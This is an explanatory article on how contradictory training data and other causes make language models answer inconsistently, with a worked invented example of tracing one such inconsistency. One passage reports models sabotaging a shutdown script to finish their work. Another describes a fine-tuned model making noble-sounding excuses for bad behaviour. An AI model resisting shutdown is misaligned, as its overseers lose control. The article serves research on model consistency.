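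Dates work better for facts that have changed. If one page gives Mount Bartle Frere's height "before the 2016 survey" and another gives it "since the 2016 survey", the dates distinguish the inputs, and a model can learn both heights without a conflict. Liu and Roth mention earlier work on models that use timestamps for this purpose. A page's publication date isn't always enough, though, because a new page can repeat an old figure. Users also often ask questions without a date, and Hossain and colleagues' models sometimes answered such questions with the names of former office-holders.

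Keeping both sides of a contradiction makes sense when experts dispute a fact or a label depends on judgement. Liu and Roth cite evidence that models trained on a single label per example do poorly on examples where annotators disagreed. Recording every label, or naming the source of each claim, preserves the disagreement. But naming the source doesn't prevent a model from learning a false claim. The work on negation neglect found that models learned false claims even from documents that said the claims were false.

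Dropping the flagged examples takes little effort and can work well when labels are wrong. When Li and colleagues removed the pictures their method had flagged and retrained the model, accuracy rose in all 22 of their tests with wrong labels, by an average of 11.6 percentage points. Removing the same number of random pictures changed accuracy by less than two points. On correctly labelled data, the method wrongly removed at most 1.2% of the pictures, and accuracy hardly changed on average.

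However, average accuracy can hide damage to rare groups. In the waterbird pictures, leaving out the correctly labelled exceptions to the background rule more than halved accuracy in the worst group. A method that treats unusual examples as errors could remove these pictures. One compromise for pictures is to discard only the label. *ChronoSelect* does this with suspected errors and trains the network to give similar predictions for two altered versions of each picture. For text, removing a page for one contradictory claim also removes everything else on it, and removing both sides of a contradiction may leave the model without the fact.

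## How can an inconsistent answer be traced to contradictory training data?

Random sampling, rounding errors, the wording of the question and gaps in the model's knowledge can all make answers inconsistent, so an investigator has to test for these first. Asking the question repeatedly and checking the token probabilities can then show that the model has learned two specific answers, and a search of the training data may find both. The best way to prove that the data caused the inconsistency is to retrain the model without one side of the contradiction, but people outside the company that made it can rarely do this.

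### Asking the same question again

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models 500 hard legal questions, repeating each question 20 times at temperature zero. Each question came from a US appeals court decision in which one of the three judges dissented. It gave the facts and both sides' arguments, with the names changed, and asked which party should win. The answer changed between runs on 10.6% of the questions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 43.0% for GPT-4o and 50.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

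These percentages would probably be higher with more repetitions, because a single differing reply makes a question count as unstable.

A legal expert compared pairs of opposite replies and found no unsound analysis. The replies differed in how much weight they gave the same arguments. All three models were unstable on 24 questions, compared with about 11 or 12 expected by chance. The models probably trained on many of the same court decisions, so we might expect more overlap if contradictions in those texts were the main cause of the instability. This is only weak evidence against that cause, because a split shows up at temperature zero only when the two answers are nearly tied.

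*Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025) describes another study, of about 12,000 runs, conducted by the article's writer. The researcher gave legal tasks to two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models and repeated each task 1,000 times. Two replies counted as consistent only if their reasoning and conclusions both agreed. The ranges cover the four models.

| Task | Consistency, complex version | Consistency, simpler version |
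|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on legal knowledge | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Applying the law to new facts | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Finding and citing authorities | Below 26% | 21–75% |

The format may explain part of the gap, because a multiple-choice answer leaves much less room for variation than a list of cited cases.

Newer models rarely contradict themselves on short, clear questions. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5, 175 such questions 20 times each, such as whether it's fine to drive home after four beers. Another model sorted the replies into incompatible positions, and the researchers calculated the effective number of positions as e^H, where H is the entropy of the split. Two equally common positions count as 2, and a split of 19 replies to one counts as 1.22.

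The average was 1.06, and each model took the same position every time on between 71% and 94% of the questions. But most of the questions concern values, advice or the model itself, so we can infer little from this result about how models answer questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree.

### Rewording a question or linking it to others

In the survey *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) distinguish tests that reword the question from tests that repeat it unchanged. They warn that repeating it at a high temperature can exaggerate inconsistency, because the model then picks words it normally wouldn't. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues found that even subtle differences in the prompt could change models' interpretations of legal texts.

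A model can also give incompatible answers to different questions. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked 12 models to compare every pair of items in a set, such as which of two events came first. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, no timeline fits all three answers. The researchers arranged the items in an order that fitted most of the answers, then counted the answers that contradicted it. On three sets of 20 dated items, GPT-4o's inconsistency score was between 1% and 14%, and the much smaller Llama-3-8B's was between 24% and 27%.

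Some of these failures clearly had causes other than contradictory data. Many models confused east and west because they misjudged negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°. In another test, which used an invented map, GPT-4o made no errors when the prompt gave coordinates, but erred over 70% of the time when the prompt gave each place's position relative to the previous one. The training data couldn't have contained contradictory facts about these places, because the researchers had just invented them.

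*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested newer models with linked questions about probability. For example, a model might say that there is a 30% chance that a news source is careless, and that its report has a 40% chance of being true if the source is careless and a 90% chance if it isn't. These figures imply that the report has a 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 75%, chance of being true. If the model answers 60% when asked directly, it contradicts itself by 0.69 in log-odds.

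The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than two percentage points, but 0.37 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. The prompts supplied the evidence, so these gaps also came mainly from the models' reasoning.

Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to see which gaps persisted. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. After a correction for variation between wordings, the persistent gap was 0.11 for GLM, which could be due to chance, and 0.28 for Gemini. Averaging several replies would therefore help GLM more than Gemini.

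### Constant and variable errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's errors into a constant part (bias) and a variable part (variance). A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias. The researchers usually collected at least 30 replies to each question and calculated variance as a share of the total error. This share was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer. When they averaged several replies from o4-mini, variance shrank in proportion to the number of replies, while bias stayed the same.

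Graham and colleagues criticise this measure because the variable share can rise when a model becomes more accurate but no less consistent. On a multiple-choice question, a model that is right eight times out of nine gets a variable share of 100%, because its most common answer is correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once is equally inconsistent but gets 12.5%. Hägele and colleagues had reported that larger models were often more inconsistent on the hardest questions. When Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the same data, the largest model was more consistent than the smallest in all three model families.

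Contradictory data can cause both constant and variable errors. A model that assigns a probability of 75% to a false answer will give that answer every time at temperature 0, but only about 75% of the time at temperature 1. We therefore can't tell whether contradictory data caused an error just from whether the error is constant or variable.

### Rival causes and their tests

Each of the following causes can make a model's answers differ even if its training data contain no contradiction on the subject.

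| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Set the temperature to zero | The answers stop varying |
| Numerical differences between server runs | Run the model alone on fixed hardware | Answers that varied at temperature zero stop varying |
| Sensitivity to wording | Ask in several wordings, many times each | Each wording gets its own steady answer |
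| Conflicting documents in the prompt | Remove the documents and turn off web search | The second answer disappears |
| Changed system prompt or model version | Repeat the question with the old prompt and version | The old answer returns |
| Ambiguity or lack of preference | Clarify the question or add a neutral option | The model settles on one answer |
| Ignorance | Count the different answers | There are many, with no clear favourites |

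An inconsistent answer can have several causes at once. For example, a model can learn two different answers from contradictory pages, and random sampling can then make it give one answer on some runs and the other on the rest. Setting the temperature to zero hides the second answer but doesn't remove it from the model.

Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical replies either. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result, and a server may change that order depending on how many requests it processes together. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen3 model at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. When the lab made the calculation independent of the other requests,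 all 1,000 replies were identical. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the lab says it considers varying server load the main reason for such differences. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random seed doesn't remove them, because the seed only controls sampling.

These numerical differences are too small to overturn a confident answer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 next-token predictions from a small Qwen model when it processed each text alone and in batches of 32. The most likely token changed in 62 cases, or 0.19%. In all 62, the logits of the top two tokens had differed by less than 0.05, so the first was at most about 5% more probable than the second. Running each text alone a second time changed nothing. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four models 50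 times and found that only probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably. Rounding can therefore decide between two answers only when something else, such as contradictory data, has left them nearly tied.

Rounding can also change an unimportant word early in a long reply and so change the reasoning that follows. If every token had a 0.19% chance of changing, a 500-token reply would have a 61% chance of at least one change, compared with 0.6% for a three-token reply. Short replies are therefore better for tracing a cause. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked for step-by-step analysis, so some of the instability they found may have started this way.

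To separate the effect of wording from random variation, Graham and colleagues asked 20 factual questions under three framings, such as a neutral one, one offering a tip and one making a threat. Framing explains all of the variation if a model always answers yes with the tip and no with the threat, and none if it answers yes half the time with both. In models whose answers varied appreciably, most of the variation occurred within the same framing. Each of the 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models took a single position on at least 17 of the questions.

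They also cite two cases in which a clearer prompt changed the result. In one, models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work, but largely stopped once the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority. In the other, GPT-4o seemed to value the lives of people from some countries more than others. When researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

It is harder for users to rule out a change in the model version, since a company can update its service without their noticing. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI provides a code called a system fingerprint to help track such changes. If two replies have different codes, the difference between them may come from a change to the service.

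### Tracing an invented case

Suppose an assistant tells one user that the Pellow Bridge (an invented example) opened in 1931 and tells another that it opened in 1934. An investigator starts a new conversation for each test, always with the same model version, no documents and no web search. Each time, the investigator asks, "In what year did the Pellow Bridge open to traffic? Reply with the year only." Specifying "open to traffic" keeps the model from giving the year the builders finished.

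The investigator first asks the question 50 times at temperature 1. The model answers 1931 in 36 replies, 1934 in 13 and 1913 in one. From these counts, we can estimate that the model answers 1934 about 16% to 40% of the time. A model that was only guessing would probably have named many more years.

At temperature zero, all 50 replies give 1931. Random sampling therefore explains why the answers varied, but not why the other answer was nearly always 1934. The investigator then tries ten wordings at temperature zero. Eight produce 1931, and two that mention "the new crossing at Pellow" produce 1934. Perhaps the pages that give 1934 use similar words.

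The model's developer lets users see token probabilities. After "19", the model gives "31" a probability of 70%, "34" a probability of 27% and all other tokens a combined 3%. Treating the remainder as a single answer, the effective number of answers is about 2.0. For comparison, the investigator asks about a footbridge that the model is unlikely to have learned about. The model spreads its probability almost evenly over 20 different years, so the effective number is close to 20.

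If the developer doesn't provide probabilities, the 50 replies are a rough substitute. But users can't choose the temperature for some reasoning models. For example, OpenAI had fixed o1's temperature at 1, so Blair-Stanek and Van Durme couldn't set it to zero.

An investigator can also add an irrelevant number to the prompt, as with the bank balance and the height of Mount Bartle Frere. The investigator puts "I have $1,934 in the bank" before the question, then tries $1,937 instead. Suppose each cue adds 2 to the log-odds of the matching year. The odds of 1934 against 1931 would rise from 0.39 to 2.9, making 1934 the more likely answer. If 1937 started with a probability of 0.1%, it would rise only to about 0.7%. A large difference between the effects of the two cues would suggest that 1934 was already a strong candidate.

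The investigator then searches an open collection of web pages for both years and finds 41 pages that give 1931 as the opening year and 14 that give 1934, most of them apparently copied from one local history site. The ratio is close to that of the model's probabilities, which is consistent with the model having learned both years from such pages. The investigator still needs to read the pages, because some that mention 1934 might be about a repair or a different bridge. If the only bridge that opened in 1934 were a neighbouring one with a similar name, the model might have confused the two bridges even if its training data contained no contradiction.

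### How strong is the evidence?

Finding a matching contradiction in the training data or on the web suggests, but does not prove, that the model's inconsistency came from it. Contradictions are common, so an investigator who looks for a second answer will often find one, whether or not the model learned it from that source. In the invented case, the match is more convincing because the model strongly favors two specific years and the search found both. The evidence would be weaker if the investigator had searched for ten years and reported only the one that matched.

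Influence estimates are stronger evidence, because they use the model's weights to calculate roughly how each page affected its answer. The 14 pages should rank among those that most increased the probability of 1934, and the 41 pages should have reduced it. But the estimates are approximate, and in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests most of the highest-ranked sentences didn't state the fact in question.

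The strongest test is to retrain the model without the 14 pages. If the probability of 1934 fell from 27% to 1%, those pages would almost certainly be the cause. If it stayed near 27%, the model must have learned the year elsewhere, perhaps from pages the search had missed. The test also needs comparison runs that leave out 14 unrelated pages, and several random seeds, because retrained models can disagree even when their data are identical. Pham and colleagues ran a small-scale version of this test by training matched models with and without a second biography of the same person.

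Outsiders can change some of a commercial model's training data through fine-tuning services. Graham and colleagues used one to train GPT-4.1 on narrow sets of examples. When asked who it was, the version trained on insecure code described itself in five incompatible ways, and its answers amounted to about 2.4 positions per question. The researchers suggest that the original model's harmless tendencies remained active beside the new ones and sometimes produced noble-sounding excuses for bad behaviour. Training GPT-4.1 on politically slanted answers about economics also made it less consistent, but mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples restored its original consistency.

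This shows that training data can affect consistency, though the researchers ran only a few trials. They varied how narrow the new examples were and left the original training data unchanged, so they did not test the effect of removing a contradiction. A customer can train a commercial model on new examples in this way, but can't remove the pages it has already learned from.

The developers of most commercial models don't publish the weights or the full training data. Novikova and colleagues note that access to both helps researchers investigate the root causes of inconsistency. Outsiders need the weights to calculate influence estimates and the data to know which pages to remove. The live web is a poor substitute for the data because it includes pages written after the model was trained and lacks pages that have since disappeared.

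Even with the data, outsiders would need the developer's training methods and enough computing power to repeat the training several times. They could run the test on a smaller open model with published data, but this would show only that the pages can cause such an inconsistency, not that they did so in the commercial model. If all 14 pages came late in training, the developer might avoid a full retraining by resuming from a checkpoint saved before the first of them.
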